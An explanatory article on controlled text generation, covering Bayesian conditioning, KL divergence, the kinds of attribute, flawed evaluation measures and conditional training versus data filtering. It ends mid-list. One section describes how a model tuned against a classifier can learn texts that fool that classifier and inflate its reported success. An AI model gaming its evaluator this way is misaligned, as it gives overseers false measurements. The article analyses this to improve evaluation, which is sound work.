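# Controlled text generation: training language models for style, sentiment, length and reduced bias, compared with filtering their output

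## What it means to control generated text

Controlled text generation means making a language model produce text with a chosen property, which researchers call an attribute, such as positive sentiment, a formal tone, a length of 100 words or freedom from stereotypes. A language model is a program that writes by predicting one piece of text after another. A developer can train the model to produce an attribute, or leave the model unchanged and either choose among finished texts or adjust its word choices as it writes. These methods differ in cost, in who can use them, and in which attributes they can control.

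OpenAI publishes sample answers to "Do ants farm fungi?" in several of the "personalities" that ChatGPT users can select. The Efficient answer is 37 words long and opens "Yes. Several ant species, mainly in the tribe Attini, cultivate fungi for food." The Professional answer is equally serious but runs to about 140 words and explains the farming step by step. The Quirky answer is 29 words long and calls ants "the original agriculturalists" with their own "subterranean mushroom ranches". The Cynical answer, at about 90 words, opens "Yes, and they're weirdly good at it" and ends with a remark about people who can't keep a houseplant alive.

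Two of the answers are plain and two are playful, with a short and a long version in each tone. All four include the fact that ants farm fungi, but the rest of their content differs. The 29-word answer is too short to explain how the farming works, yet it includes a remark about dinosaurs that the others don't. OpenAI says a personality changes how ChatGPT communicates, but not what it can do or its safety rules. That is roughly right, but changing the manner of an answer tends to change some of its content too.

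### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Modern vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025, *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*). The model computes each token's probability of coming next, given the text so far. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, it can produce a wrong answer even when the model's best guess is right. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, which describes an early model built for control, give the example of a question about the capital of Australia. A good model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Melbourne, Sydney and Perth.

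The probability of a whole text x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". If "cold" follows "The soup was" with probability 0.4, and a full stop follows "cold" with probability 0.5, then the ending "cold." has probability 0.2. The earlier tokens include the user's prompt, so p(x) is always the probability of a text given some prompt.

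These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous, general collection of text and adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue almost any text in the style of its sources, including rude ones.

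Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same objective but uses a much smaller, curated set of requests with good answers. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes it less as a source of new abilities than as a way to bring out and format those the model already has, for instance by getting it to follow instructions or keep to a persona.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers rather than from correct answers supplied to it. A person or a program gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more probable. The reward can reflect human preferences or the result of an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

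Real training runs have more stages than this sequence. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, divides the first part alone into pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts. Supervised fine-tuning, tuning on preferences between answers and reinforcement learning come after that. For its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek used a little fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then fine-tuning on the best outputs of the model so far, then reinforcement learning again, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) recounts. Many developers use the name "base model" only for the product of pretraining. In the theory of control, the base model is the model before the control in question is applied, whatever training it has already had, and p(x) is that model's distribution.

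### The ideal controlled distribution

Take an attribute a, say "positive", and suppose that every text x has some probability p(a | x) of counting as positive. In practice the number comes from an attribute classifier, a second program that reads a text and returns a value between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the distribution of the base model's texts among those that have the attribute:

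p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". One multiplies the two numbers for each text and divides each product by the sum of all the products, so the results add up to 1.

Suppose a model has written "The soup was" and, to keep the arithmetic small, can finish the sentence with only four words.

| Word | Base probability | Chance of being positive | Product | Controlled probability (rounded) |
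|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| cold | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| fine | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| superb | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 0.51, the share of sentences that are positive without control. "Cold" falls from the most likely word to the least likely, and the probability of "superb" nearly doubles. The probability of "fine" hardly changes, because sentences with "fine" are positive at almost exactly the average rate.

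A model instructed to be positive still produces "cold" about one time in thirteen. One reader in ten would take that sentence as praise, since some soups, such as gazpacho, are served cold, and those cases rightly stay in. A new group of readers with the same habits would call 78% of the controlled sentences positive, up from 51%. A stricter attribute, such as accepting only "good" and "superb", gives those words controlled probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and raises the share judged positive to 92.5%.

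This view of control is now common. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) describes it in Bayesian terms, with the language model as the prior, the attribute probability as the likelihood, and the controlled distribution as the posterior. *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (2021) interprets control the same way and traces the idea to two earlier papers, one by Dathathri and colleagues and one by Yang and Klein. In that account, p(a | x) sets the condition, and p(x) keeps the output within the range of sentences that people write.

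This division between classifier and base model matters most for fluency. The string "good superb good yes" might get a top score from a sentiment classifier, but the base model gives it almost no probability, so the product of the two stays tiny. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats fluency, helpfulness and diversity as requirements equal in importance to the attribute itself. One of its examples of failure is a reply to a gardener, "Tomatoes need sun water good grow," which is on topic but not a usable sentence. In another, the reply to a nasty remark about someone's child is "I can't answer", which is harmless but doesn't help the user.

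Proper conditioning also preserves variety. In the strict version of the soup example, the controlled model still prefers "good" to "superb" by three to one, as the base model did. According to Lipkin and colleagues, proper conditioning differs from other ways of satisfying a constraint because acceptable texts keep their relative probabilities. A system that always wrote "superb" would satisfy a sentiment classifier but would be of little use for writing restaurant reviews.

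The formula protects content less well, because it leaves alone only what has no connection with the attribute. "Cold" is both a complaint and a fact about the soup, so if the soup really was cold, the controlled model has become less truthful. Liang and colleagues accept this for sentiment control, where they say emotional tone takes priority over factual accuracy. They also note that if the positive texts in the training data are often about science and the negative ones about finance, a model may treat the topic as part of the sentiment and write about science when asked for something positive. They present this as a learning error, which it can be. But even a flawless classifier would cause some drift of this kind, because the positive texts in such a collection really are more often about science. The practical remedy is to fix the topic in the prompt, so that p(x) already covers only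 texts on that topic.

A bigger obstacle stands between the formula and a working program. The model commits itself one token at a time, whereas tone or politeness belongs to the text as a whole. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, write out the exact rule for a single step:

p(xᵢ | earlier tokens, a) ∝ p(xᵢ | earlier tokens) · p(a | earlier tokens, xᵢ)

The last factor is the chance that the finished text will have the attribute if this token comes next. Computing it means averaging over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible continuations of twenty tokens, so nobody computes the average exactly for a real language model. Methods that steer the model during generation have to estimate it.

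Checking each token only as it arrives gives a poor estimate of the true conditional distribution. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which no word may have more than five characters. A program that forbids only immediate violations can get as far as "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then has no sensible way to continue. The true conditional distribution would have made that path improbable many words earlier, in favour of sentences that can be finished sensibly within the rule.

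### How far control moves a model

To change the attribute and disturb little else, developers need a measure of how much control has changed the model's output. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability of each text under the controlled model with its probability under the base model. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, over texts that the controlled model generates. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the controlled model concentrates on texts that the base model rarely produced.

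In the soup example, the factors are 1.76 for "good", 0.20 for "cold", 0.98 for "fine" and 1.96 for "superb". The average of their natural logarithms, weighted by the controlled probabilities, is 0.30. Other ways of finishing the sentence compare as follows.

| Way of finishing the sentence | Positive, according to readers | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 51% | 0 |
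| Conditioning on the chances above | 78% | 0.30 |
| Only "good" and "superb", in their old proportion | 92.5% | 0.92 |
| Always "good" | 90% | 1.20 |
| Always "superb" | 100% | 2.30 |

Always writing "good" moves the model further from the base model than the two-word version does, and readers find the result slightly less positive. In general, among all the ways to produce only acceptable texts, keeping their original relative proportions gives the smallest divergence. The table also shows that going from 92.5% to 100% adds more divergence than reaching 92.5% did.

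For a yes-or-no constraint, the divergence equals −log Z, where Z is the share of the base model's output that is acceptable. Lipkin and colleagues use this formula to analyse running time. Drawing from the base model until an output is acceptable takes 1/Z draws on average. With "good" and "superb" as the acceptable words, Z is 0.4, the divergence is 0.92 and the average is 2.5 draws. If one output in a thousand is acceptable, the divergence is 6.9 and the average is a thousand draws. Rare attributes therefore take many draws to obtain this way, however good the checker is.

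KL divergence is only a rough measure of harm, though, because a lost fact and a lost cliché count the same if the model was equally likely to write either. Two controlled models with the same KL divergence from their base model can differ greatly in quality, so someone still has to read the output to judge it.

### Where control can enter

Generated text can be controlled in four places: in training, in the prompt, in decoding (the step that uses the model's probabilities to choose tokens) and in the finished text.

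Training requires data, computation and usually a new run for each new attribute. Weng and colleagues add that it risks damaging the model's general fluency and diversity. However, the trained attribute doesn't add to the cost of generating each answer. Only someone who can change the model's weights can train it. If the weights are downloadable, anyone with suitable hardware can do so. If the model is closed, the owner decides whether to allow training and can later withdraw access. OpenAI stopped letting new customers fine-tune its models through its self-serve platform on May 7, 2026. Existing active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a company email that a customer quotes in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

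Anyone can write a prompt, and it adds only a few tokens to each request. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality*, a guide for software developers, includes instructions for an "efficient" assistant that rule out greetings, emojis and closing remarks. Given these instructions and a request for a tomato soup shopping list, the model returned only the list. Since December 2025, ChatGPT users have also been able to choose more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji and list formatting in the settings, without writing a prompt, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) reported. Both methods depend on earlier training. A model fresh from pretraining has not been trained to follow instructions, and may continue a request for brevity by generating more requests.

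Decoding-time steering requires extra computation at each token and access to the next-token probabilities, which are available to whoever runs the model but mostly not to customers of a closed model. The crudest such control is temperature, a setting that determines how closely the random choice of tokens sticks to the likeliest ones. Customers can't always change even this setting. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user tried to set it to 0.1 for the small model gpt-5-nano and got an error message saying that only the default value of 1 was allowed. According to a list of settings in the same thread, a related model, gpt-5-chat-latest, accepted changes to temperature and to the scores of individual tokens, but did not return the probabilities.

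Anyone who receives a model's output can check the finished text, but drafts that fail the check are discarded and the time spent waiting for them is lost. Companies often build such a check into the product around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model from the "AI system" that people use, which may include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers.

Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that training can't be enough for reliable control. What counts as acceptable depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, and nobody can list all of these before training, so they want a mechanism that monitors and corrects the model as it runs. Their argument is convincing about guarantees but less so about ordinary performance, because a trained model can respond to circumstances described in its prompt, including many that nobody listed. Filtering, by contrast,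 can only select from what the model already writes. If one text in a million has the desired attribute, the checker will go through a million drafts on average before it finds one, and in that case it makes more sense to change p(x) itself.

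## Kinds of attribute and how control is measured

Filtering drafts and measuring whether training worked both require a way to check whether a text has the requested attribute. A short program can check for "exactly 60 words". Checking for "sarcastic" would require information about who is speaking, and a single text often doesn't contain enough information to determine whether it is "unbiased". It therefore helps to sort attributes by the information needed to check them.

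### Four kinds of attribute

A program can count some attributes, such as length or the presence of required words, but the result can depend on how it defines a word. *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2025) asked a fine-tuned model for a text with "demonstrate", "neck" and "tie". The model wrote a story containing "demonstrate", "tying a knot" and "necktie". A program that searches for strings of letters finds all three words, because "necktie" contains both "neck" and "tie". A program that compares whole words finds only "demonstrate". If it first reduces every word to its dictionary form, or lemma, it also finds "tie" in "tying", but still not "neck". A teacher who had set the three words as an exercise would probably reject the story. Models can also miss a required length. Two fine-tuned models in the same paper, asked for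 exactly 60 words, wrote 57 and 64.

A reader can judge sentiment, toxicity and formality from the text alone, but they cannot be measured by counting. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". If the next word is "her", the sentence describes violence, even though no list of offensive words would include "her". Researchers usually check these attributes with a classifier trained on human labels, but people disagree about the labels. For their training data, Liu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators had marked it toxic, and as non-toxic only if none had. This left out the hard cases, such as comments that a third of the annotators had marked toxic.

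Other attributes depend on the context or the author. "Great, another meeting" is sarcastic if the speaker hates meetings and enthusiastic if they love them, so a classifier that reads only the words can't tell which is meant. Whether a text is "in my style" depends on who is asking, so the checker needs samples of that person's writing. In the notation used earlier, p(a | x) has to become p(a | x, c), where c is the context. Many everyday editing requests also depend on context. For example, checking whether a revision followed the instruction "make this more formal" requires the original text.

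Bias often belongs only to many texts together. One biography of a male engineer shows nothing wrong. A thousand biographies of engineers, 950 of them men, may well do so, yet a filter that reads them one at a time has no reason to reject any of them. The requirement has to apply to the whole collection, as a distributional constraint. (An openly insulting sentence about women is biased on its own, and a classifier can look for it as it looks for toxicity.)

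Surveys classify attributes differently. Liang and colleagues distinguish content control, which they also call linguistic or "hard" control, from attribute control, which they call semantic or "soft". Hard control roughly matches what a program can count. They use "attribute" more narrowly than is common, since the usual sense includes length and required words. Lorandi and Belz (2023), in *How to Control Sentiment in Text Generation*, sort the attributes in 19 papers into polarity (sentiment and toxicity), content (such as topic) and syntax (such as tense). Both schemes classify requests by the aspect of language they concern, which helps in finding papers. Neither separates sarcasm from sentiment, or a lopsided set of biographies from a rude sentence, though these need quite different checkers.

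The wording of a request can also change which kind of attribute is being controlled. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) specify the same goal at three levels: be enthusiastic, use celebratory emphasis, and include the word "hooray". They had a language model score the results from 0 to 4. On eight sentiment goals as broad as "be enthusiastic", a plain prompt to the small model Gemma 2 9B averaged 2.87, and a method that shifts the model's internal activations averaged 2.79. On eight goals as specific as including "hooray", the prompt averaged 2.57 and the other method 0.07. A good score on a broad attribute is therefore weak evidence of control over a specific version of it.

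### Attributes with degrees

Some attributes are either present or absent, such as the word "neck", while others, such as playfulness, vary by degree. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) gives samples from a system with adjustable levels. At a low level of playfulness, the system describes a large language model as "an advanced type of artificial intelligence", and one level higher as "like a super-smart digital brain" and "a chatbot with a PhD". *SAC* (2025) argues that personality also varies by degree, as psychologists hold, and scores each trait on a five-point scale.

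A yes-or-no score can't show whether a model has matched the requested degree of an attribute. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked models for the same text at five levels of an attribute, then had GPT-4.1 compare the results in pairs. They report the rank correlation between the requested order and the judged order, which is 1 when the two agree completely. For humour in written arguments, Gemma 3 12B reached 0.95 and an 11-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.76. But rank correlation ignores the size of the differences between texts, so five nearly identical texts would get a perfect score if each were slightly funnier than the last.

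In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) score each attribute from 0 to 1. They calculate "miscalibration" by dividing the error in the requested direction by the size of the requested change. If a user wants formality raised from 0.3 to 0.5 and the model raises it to 0.8, the error is 0.3 and the requested change is 0.2, so the miscalibration is 1.5. A yes-or-no grader would count this as a success because the text did become more formal.

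Their formality score is calculated from the parts of speech in a text, which makes the grading repeatable, but an insult with the right mix of nouns and verbs would still score as formal. They also measure unrequested changes to other attributes. A model can do well on that measure by returning the original text unchanged, as Llama 3.1 8B did in 135 of 1,024 cases, so the two measures should be reported together.

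### What the standard measures miss

Most papers on control report control success, the share of outputs that a classifier labels as having the requested attribute. They usually also score fluency and variety, and sometimes include human ratings. Lorandi and Belz (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, applied the same automatic measures to twelve systems, and their data show several faults in the measures.

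A control success rate means little unless it is compared with the score a system would get by ignoring the request. If half of the requests are for positive texts and half for negative ones, that score is 50%. With four equally common topics it is 25%, and if each request specifies both a sentiment and a topic, it is 12.5%.

Scores also depend on the choice of classifier. Lorandi and Belz used three sentiment classifiers, built on DistilBERT, T5 and DeBERTa. GeDi, a system that steers a model with the help of a smaller one, scored 95.0% with the DistilBERT classifier, 97.6% with T5 and 81.0% with DeBERTa. The DeBERTa classifier's own errors may explain the lower score. On Yelp reviews with known labels, it recognised nearly all the reviews in one class but only 73% in the other, presumably the positive one. GeDi did almost perfectly on negative requests and less well on positive ones, as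 would be expected if the classifier failed to recognise some positive texts.

For fluency, the usual measure is perplexity, which shows how unexpected a text is to a second language model. For a text of n tokens it is

PPL(x) = p(x)^(−1/n)

In the earlier example, the two-token ending "cold." had probability 0.2, so its perplexity is about 2.2, roughly equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens at each step. Text with lower perplexity counts as more fluent.

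In the sentiment test, Falcon 40B, a chat model from 2023, had a perplexity of 1,911 with a plain prompt. BOLT, a steering method on top of the much smaller GPT-2 Large, had 17. It is hard to believe that Falcon wrote a hundred times worse. One of the two grading models was GPT-2 XL, a close relative of the model behind BOLT, so BOLT's word choices were probably more familiar to it. Lorandi and Belz prefer a measure called SLOR, which corrects for the general frequency of the tokens so that rare words cost less:

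SLOR(x) = (ln p(x) − ln p_u(x)) / n

Here p_u(x) is the product of the tokens' probabilities without context. On this measure, where higher is better, Falcon scores 12.7 and BOLT 13.2.

SLOR, like perplexity, rewards predictable text, so repetitive writing can score well on both. In the topic test, CTRL, an early model built for control, ranked first on both measures, yet only 8.5% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 59% to 89% for the other systems. Researchers still use perplexity. For example, *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) measures fluency by GPT-2 perplexity and sentiment with a single binary classifier.

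Distinct-n, the share of n-word sequences that are distinct, would have detected CTRL's repetition. But the score depends heavily on how much text is counted, because common words recur. DExperts, the steering method of Liu and colleagues, scores 56% to 60% on single words in their own paper and 13% in the comparison by Lorandi and Belz. Liu and colleagues counted within 25 short continuations of one prompt, whereas Lorandi and Belz pooled the outputs for many prompts. Distinct-n also doesn't measure whether the text makes sense, so words drawn at random from a dictionary would score highly.

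Human evaluation can supplement automatic measures, but it also has limits. Liu and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each of 960 pairs of texts. The workers found DExperts as fluent as plain GPT-2, although its perplexity had risen from 25 to 32. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic. The automatic test showed a much larger improvement, with the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 falling from 52% to 13%.

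These two results are compatible. If every prompt carried the same risk, a 52% chance of at least one toxic text in 25 would mean that about 3% of GPT-2's texts were toxic. In most random pairs, neither text would then be toxic, and the workers would have no difference in toxicity to judge. A few hundred human ratings therefore provide little information about an attribute this rare.

Many researchers now use a strong language model instead of human raters. Labroo and colleagues found GPT-4.1's judgements fairly close to people's, but when they asked it to rank all five texts at once, it put whichever text came first in last place disproportionately often. They switched to having it compare two texts at a time, showing each pair in both orders.

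### Grading a method with its own classifier

Suppose researchers tune a system on a sentiment classifier, either by training the model to raise the classifier's score or by keeping only the drafts that pass it, and then report the share of outputs that the same classifier labels positive. The argument against this practice has three premises.

1. The classifier makes mistakes. The three sentiment classifiers in Lorandi and Belz's comparison were right on 86% to 95% of Yelp reviews, and those were ordinary reviews by people. Odd text from a tuned model may well be harder.
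2. Tuning selects for a high score, whatever the cause. A text can score highly because it is positive or because the classifier is wrong about it, and the tuning can't tell these apart.
3. When the classifier grades a text that it has already misjudged, it misjudges it again.

The reported success rate therefore includes outputs that pass by exploiting the classifier's mistakes. Suppose readers would call 50 of 100 drafts positive, and a classifier accepts 45 of those 50 and 5 of the others. Before filtering, the classifier's total is correct because its two kinds of mistake cancel out. If only the 50 accepted drafts are kept, readers would call 45 of them (90%) positive, but the classifier's figure is 100%.

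Only the second premise is open to dispute, because its force depends on how strongly a method is tuned to the classifier. Light filtering inflates the score by a few points, but a long training run can lead the model to produce texts that fool the classifier, which can inflate the score much more. Because the inflation differs between methods, it can distort their ranking as well as their scores.

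Grading with a different classifier removes this advantage but still doesn't give the true figure. If the second classifier has the same error rates but its errors are independent of the first's, it accepts on average 40.5 of the 45 good texts and 0.5 of the 5 bad ones, so the measured figure is 82% when the true one is 90%. Classifiers trained on the same data also tend to make the same mistakes, so the second may be only partly independent. Using several classifiers from different sources is about the best option for automatic grading.

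### Twelve systems on the same prompts

Before this comparison, published scores were little help in choosing a method. Lorandi and Belz cite three papers on sentiment control that each used a different set of prompts and a different classifier. In their own test, they gave every system the same four sets of prompts, 7,231 in all, and ran each system with three random seeds. The one exception was BOLT's keyword test, which was so slow that they ran it on only 35 prompts.

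The table gives the average score from three classifiers for each attribute. The chat models' scores are for a plain instruction without examples. Adding two worked examples made both models worse, with Llama 2 falling from 90.7% to 82.1% on sentiment.

| System | Where control enters | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | fine-tuning | 92.6% | 84.3% |
| DisCup | fine-tuning and decoding | 91.5% | not tested |
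| GeDi | fine-tuning and decoding | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | prompt | 90.7% | 55.6% |
| Falcon 40B | prompt | 79.8% | 45.9% |
| PPLM | decoding | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| BOLT | fine-tuning and decoding | 63.6% | not tested |
| CAT-PAW | decoding | 61.1% | 62.0% |
| DExperts | fine-tuning and decoding | 50.4% | not tested |
| CTRL | training from scratch | not tested | 40.6% |
| *Ignoring the request* | | *50%* | *25%* |

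The top systems in the sentiment column are closer than they look. Of the three classifiers, only DeBERTa scores Prior CTG above GeDi, and that classifier comes from the work that introduced Prior CTG. On the other two, GeDi averages 96.3% and Prior CTG 92.8%. The topic scores also need careful reading, because PPLM and CAT-PAW had no setting for three of the four topics. Their scores apparently come only from science and technology, which was every system's best topic.

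The 50.4% for DExperts in the table is almost certainly the result of a mistake in the set-up. DExperts multiplies each token's probability by a factor, which is the ratio of the probabilities two small models assign to that token, raised to a power α. One model is trained on positive text and the other on negative. The appendix to the comparison lists α = 0.0, which makes the factor always 1 and so turns the steering off. Liu and colleagues used α = ±3.2 for sentiment, and on neutral prompts 94% of continuations were positive when they steered towards positive sentiment. Plain GPT-2 gave 50%, so the table's figure is what one would expect without steering.

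This matters for the paper's main conclusion, that published results often fail to hold up under equal conditions. Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their scores with the original ones. Five of the new scores were lower, and the correlation between old and new was only 0.31. Without DExperts, the correlation over the remaining seven is 0.74. There is still a case for shared tests, but the evidence that earlier papers misled their readers is much weaker.

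#### Two attributes at once

Researchers often measure control of two attributes by averaging the separate scores. When Prior CTG was asked for both a sentiment and a topic, it got the sentiment right in 85.5% of texts and the topic in 64.9%, an average of 75.2%, but it got both right in only 53.9%. The last figure is the relevant one because most users who ask for a cheerful text about sports want both.

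Part of the drop is arithmetic, because two independent requirements with those success rates would both be met about 55% of the time. The rest is a loss of control. Prior CTG reached 92.4% and 82.7% when graded the same way on one attribute at a time, so it would have met both requirements 76% of the time if adding a second request had not lowered either rate.

Multi CTG, a system designed for several attributes, scored 50.1% on sentiment, 24.9% on topic and 12.5% on both. A system that ignored the request would score within a tenth of a point of these figures. As with DExperts, it seems more likely that the set-up was faulty than that the method has no effect, though here the listed settings don't show a fault.

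#### Required words

In the keyword test, each text had to include four words, such as "router", "Linux", "keyboard" and "server". C BART, a fine-tuned model that builds sentences by inserting and replacing words, included all four every time. With a plain instruction, Falcon included all four in 28.8% of its texts and Llama 2 in 27.6%, although nearly 90% of Llama 2's texts contained at least one. One of the lemma-matching programs scored C BART at 98.9% instead of 100%, probably because the program itself made errors.

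C BART succeeded, but its text was less fluent than Llama 2's, with a SLOR of 9.7 against 13.2. The task was also awkward because the required words had to fit into a text with a fixed and usually unrelated opening, and the chat models had a limit of 100 tokens.

Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised systems consistently beat general-purpose chat models. Their data support this for required words and topics, but on sentiment, Llama 2 came within two points of the best system when given a one-sentence instruction. They ran each system's published code as a black box, with settings meant to follow the original papers, and used no human raters. They selected the specialised systems from a literature search in September 2023, and the two chat models date from the same year, so the study is best read as a careful record of that generation of methods.

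### Tests of current models

Prompted models still seem to do worse on attributes that can be counted than on those that a reader judges. *ComplexIF* (2026) gave 14 models conversations with several requirements at once. On average they met 90.6% of the requirements that call for judgement, such as keeping to a persona, but only 37.5% of those that a program can check. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every checkable requirement in 48.4% of tasks. Some of the gap may come from the grading, since a program rejects a text that is one word too long, while a judge can be lenient about a persona. The checkable requirements were also unusually strict, and some required a keyword at an exact position in the text.

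Scores are much higher on a test with a different selection of requirements. In *LIFT* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.97 on short structured prompts with few constraints and 0.93 on those with the most. Claude Fable 5 fell from 0.92 to 0.81, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0.71 to 0.57. Scores fall in both tests as the number of constraints increases, but the gap between 37.5% and 0.93 is largely due to the researchers' choice of requirements.

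A program that checks for an attribute can also give wrong results because it grades the wrong text. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) required models to put their answers between special tags, which Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 46.9% of cases. When the tags were missing, the program graded the model's reasoning along with its answer, and many constraints failed for that reason alone. The model met 42.1% of constraints individually and all of them together in 39.4% of cases. The missing tags made this difference small, which could be mistaken for skill at combining constraints.

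## Labelling training text or leaving it out

A developer who wants polite output can change p(x) by labelling the rude text in the training data, or deleting it, and then training the model to predict the next token as usual. Researchers call the first method conditional training and the second data filtering. Both can use the same rudeness scores, and in theory both lead to the same distribution of texts. In practice, the resulting models differ in what they have learned and in how they respond to later training.

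### How conditional training works

Conditional training takes four steps:

1. Score each piece of training text for the attribute, with a classifier or a simpler program.
2. Put a label, called a control code, in front of the text. Text that scores above some threshold might get "polite" and the rest "rude".
3. Train the model as usual. The label is simply part of the earlier text from which the model predicts the next token.
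4. At generation, start with the wanted label.

In the formula for p(x), the control code c joins the earlier tokens:

p(x | c) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

A model can learn what a label such as "polite" means without a definition. The text that follows one label differs from the text that follows another, so using the label helps the model predict it.

If a model learns perfectly from labelled training texts, its output after the label "polite" follows the ideal controlled distribution, except that this distribution is based on the training texts rather than the base model's output. Unlike steering during generation, this method doesn't require estimating how an unfinished text will end, because every training text is complete when it is labelled. Even the first token after the label therefore reflects how texts with that label turn out. For example, after the label "positive", a review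 that opens with "The soup was cold" will tend to go on to praise a soup that is meant to be cold, such as gazpacho.

The label adds only about one token to the input at generation. But labelling doesn't remove anything from the model, so a model that has learned to write rude text after the label "rude" will do so for anyone who can supply that label.

### From source labels to ordinary requests

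*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) traces the method of labelling training text to a 2017 paper by Ficler and Goldberg. In 2019, Keskar and colleagues used the method to train CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters (weights). They labelled its 140 gigabytes of training text by source, so they needed no classifier. Wikipedia articles got one label and Amazon reviews another, while posts from Reddit forums got labels such as Horror and Legal.

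Given the label Horror and the opening "A knife", CTRL continued with a handle "pulled through the open hole in the front". With the label Reviews, it wrote that a knife "is a tool and this one does the job well". Users could also specify a review's star rating. Some training documents began with their web addresses, so users could invent an address containing a date or a person's name to get matching text.

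A fixed label is useful only to people who know that it exists. CTRL partly avoided this limit, since its codes for translation and question answering were templates that users filled in with ordinary language. Instruction tuning, the supervised fine-tuning of a model on requests paired with good answers, uses ordinary language for the whole request. When "Write a polite refusal to a wedding invitation" is paired with such a refusal, the request serves as the control code, and the model again learns what kind of text follows what kind of opening. But the wording now varies from example to example, and the model has already learned in pretraining what "polite" usually means. Users can therefore combine requests or ask for an attribute that nobody labelled.

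Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, compared fixed labels with labels written as ordinary sentences. They had a language model grade training documents from 1 to 5 and write a short critique of each. They then trained one version of a 7.5-billion-parameter model with five fixed labels, from "low" to "high", and another with the critiques. To get good work from the second version, a user starts with a description such as "Flawless accuracy and deep expertise". On eight tests of maths, programming and general knowledge, the version trained with critiques averaged 55.7 and the version trained with fixed labels averaged 53.1.

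The difference is weak evidence that sentences work better, because Cui and colleagues used the tests themselves to search through 50 critiques but had only five fixed labels to choose from. A model trained without either kind of label gained 2.8 points when they widened its choice of openings in the same way. Sentences probably work about as well as fixed labels, and they are much easier to use.

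### Leaving the text out

Data filtering starts with the same scoring step. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method for selecting good text. Developers train a classifier to tell a small, high-quality collection from a large, mixed one, then rank the documents in the large collection by score and keep the top fraction. To reduce toxicity, they rank and drop the most toxic documents.

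Filtering out documents below a politeness threshold leaves exactly those that labelling at the same threshold would mark "polite". With unlimited data and perfect learning, a model trained on the filtered text would therefore write the same things as a model trained on the labelled text and given the "polite" label. With limited data, labelling has the advantage that the model can also learn grammar, facts and arguments from the rude documents, which filtering removes.

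In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured how much a model can learn from text that developers normally discard. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from a web crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the sample. Their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample after enough passes through the data. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually helped the 330-million-parameter model, except in the run with the most shuffled text, which had not yet caught up when training stopped.

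These filters selected for quality rather than politeness, and Mohri and colleagues measured how well the models predicted cleaner text, not what the models wrote. Filtering still gave better results for developers with less computing power. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, training on all of it might become the best choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Still, the experiment supports an assumption behind conditional training, that a large enough model can learn from poor text while keeping it separate from good text. Very small models seem to lack the capacity for this.

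### Five ways to use the same scores

Korbak and colleagues compared labelling and filtering with three other methods, training every model from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. The models had 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. There were three tasks, each with an automatic scorer:

- For toxicity, the reward was minus the probability of toxicity according to a classifier called Detoxify.
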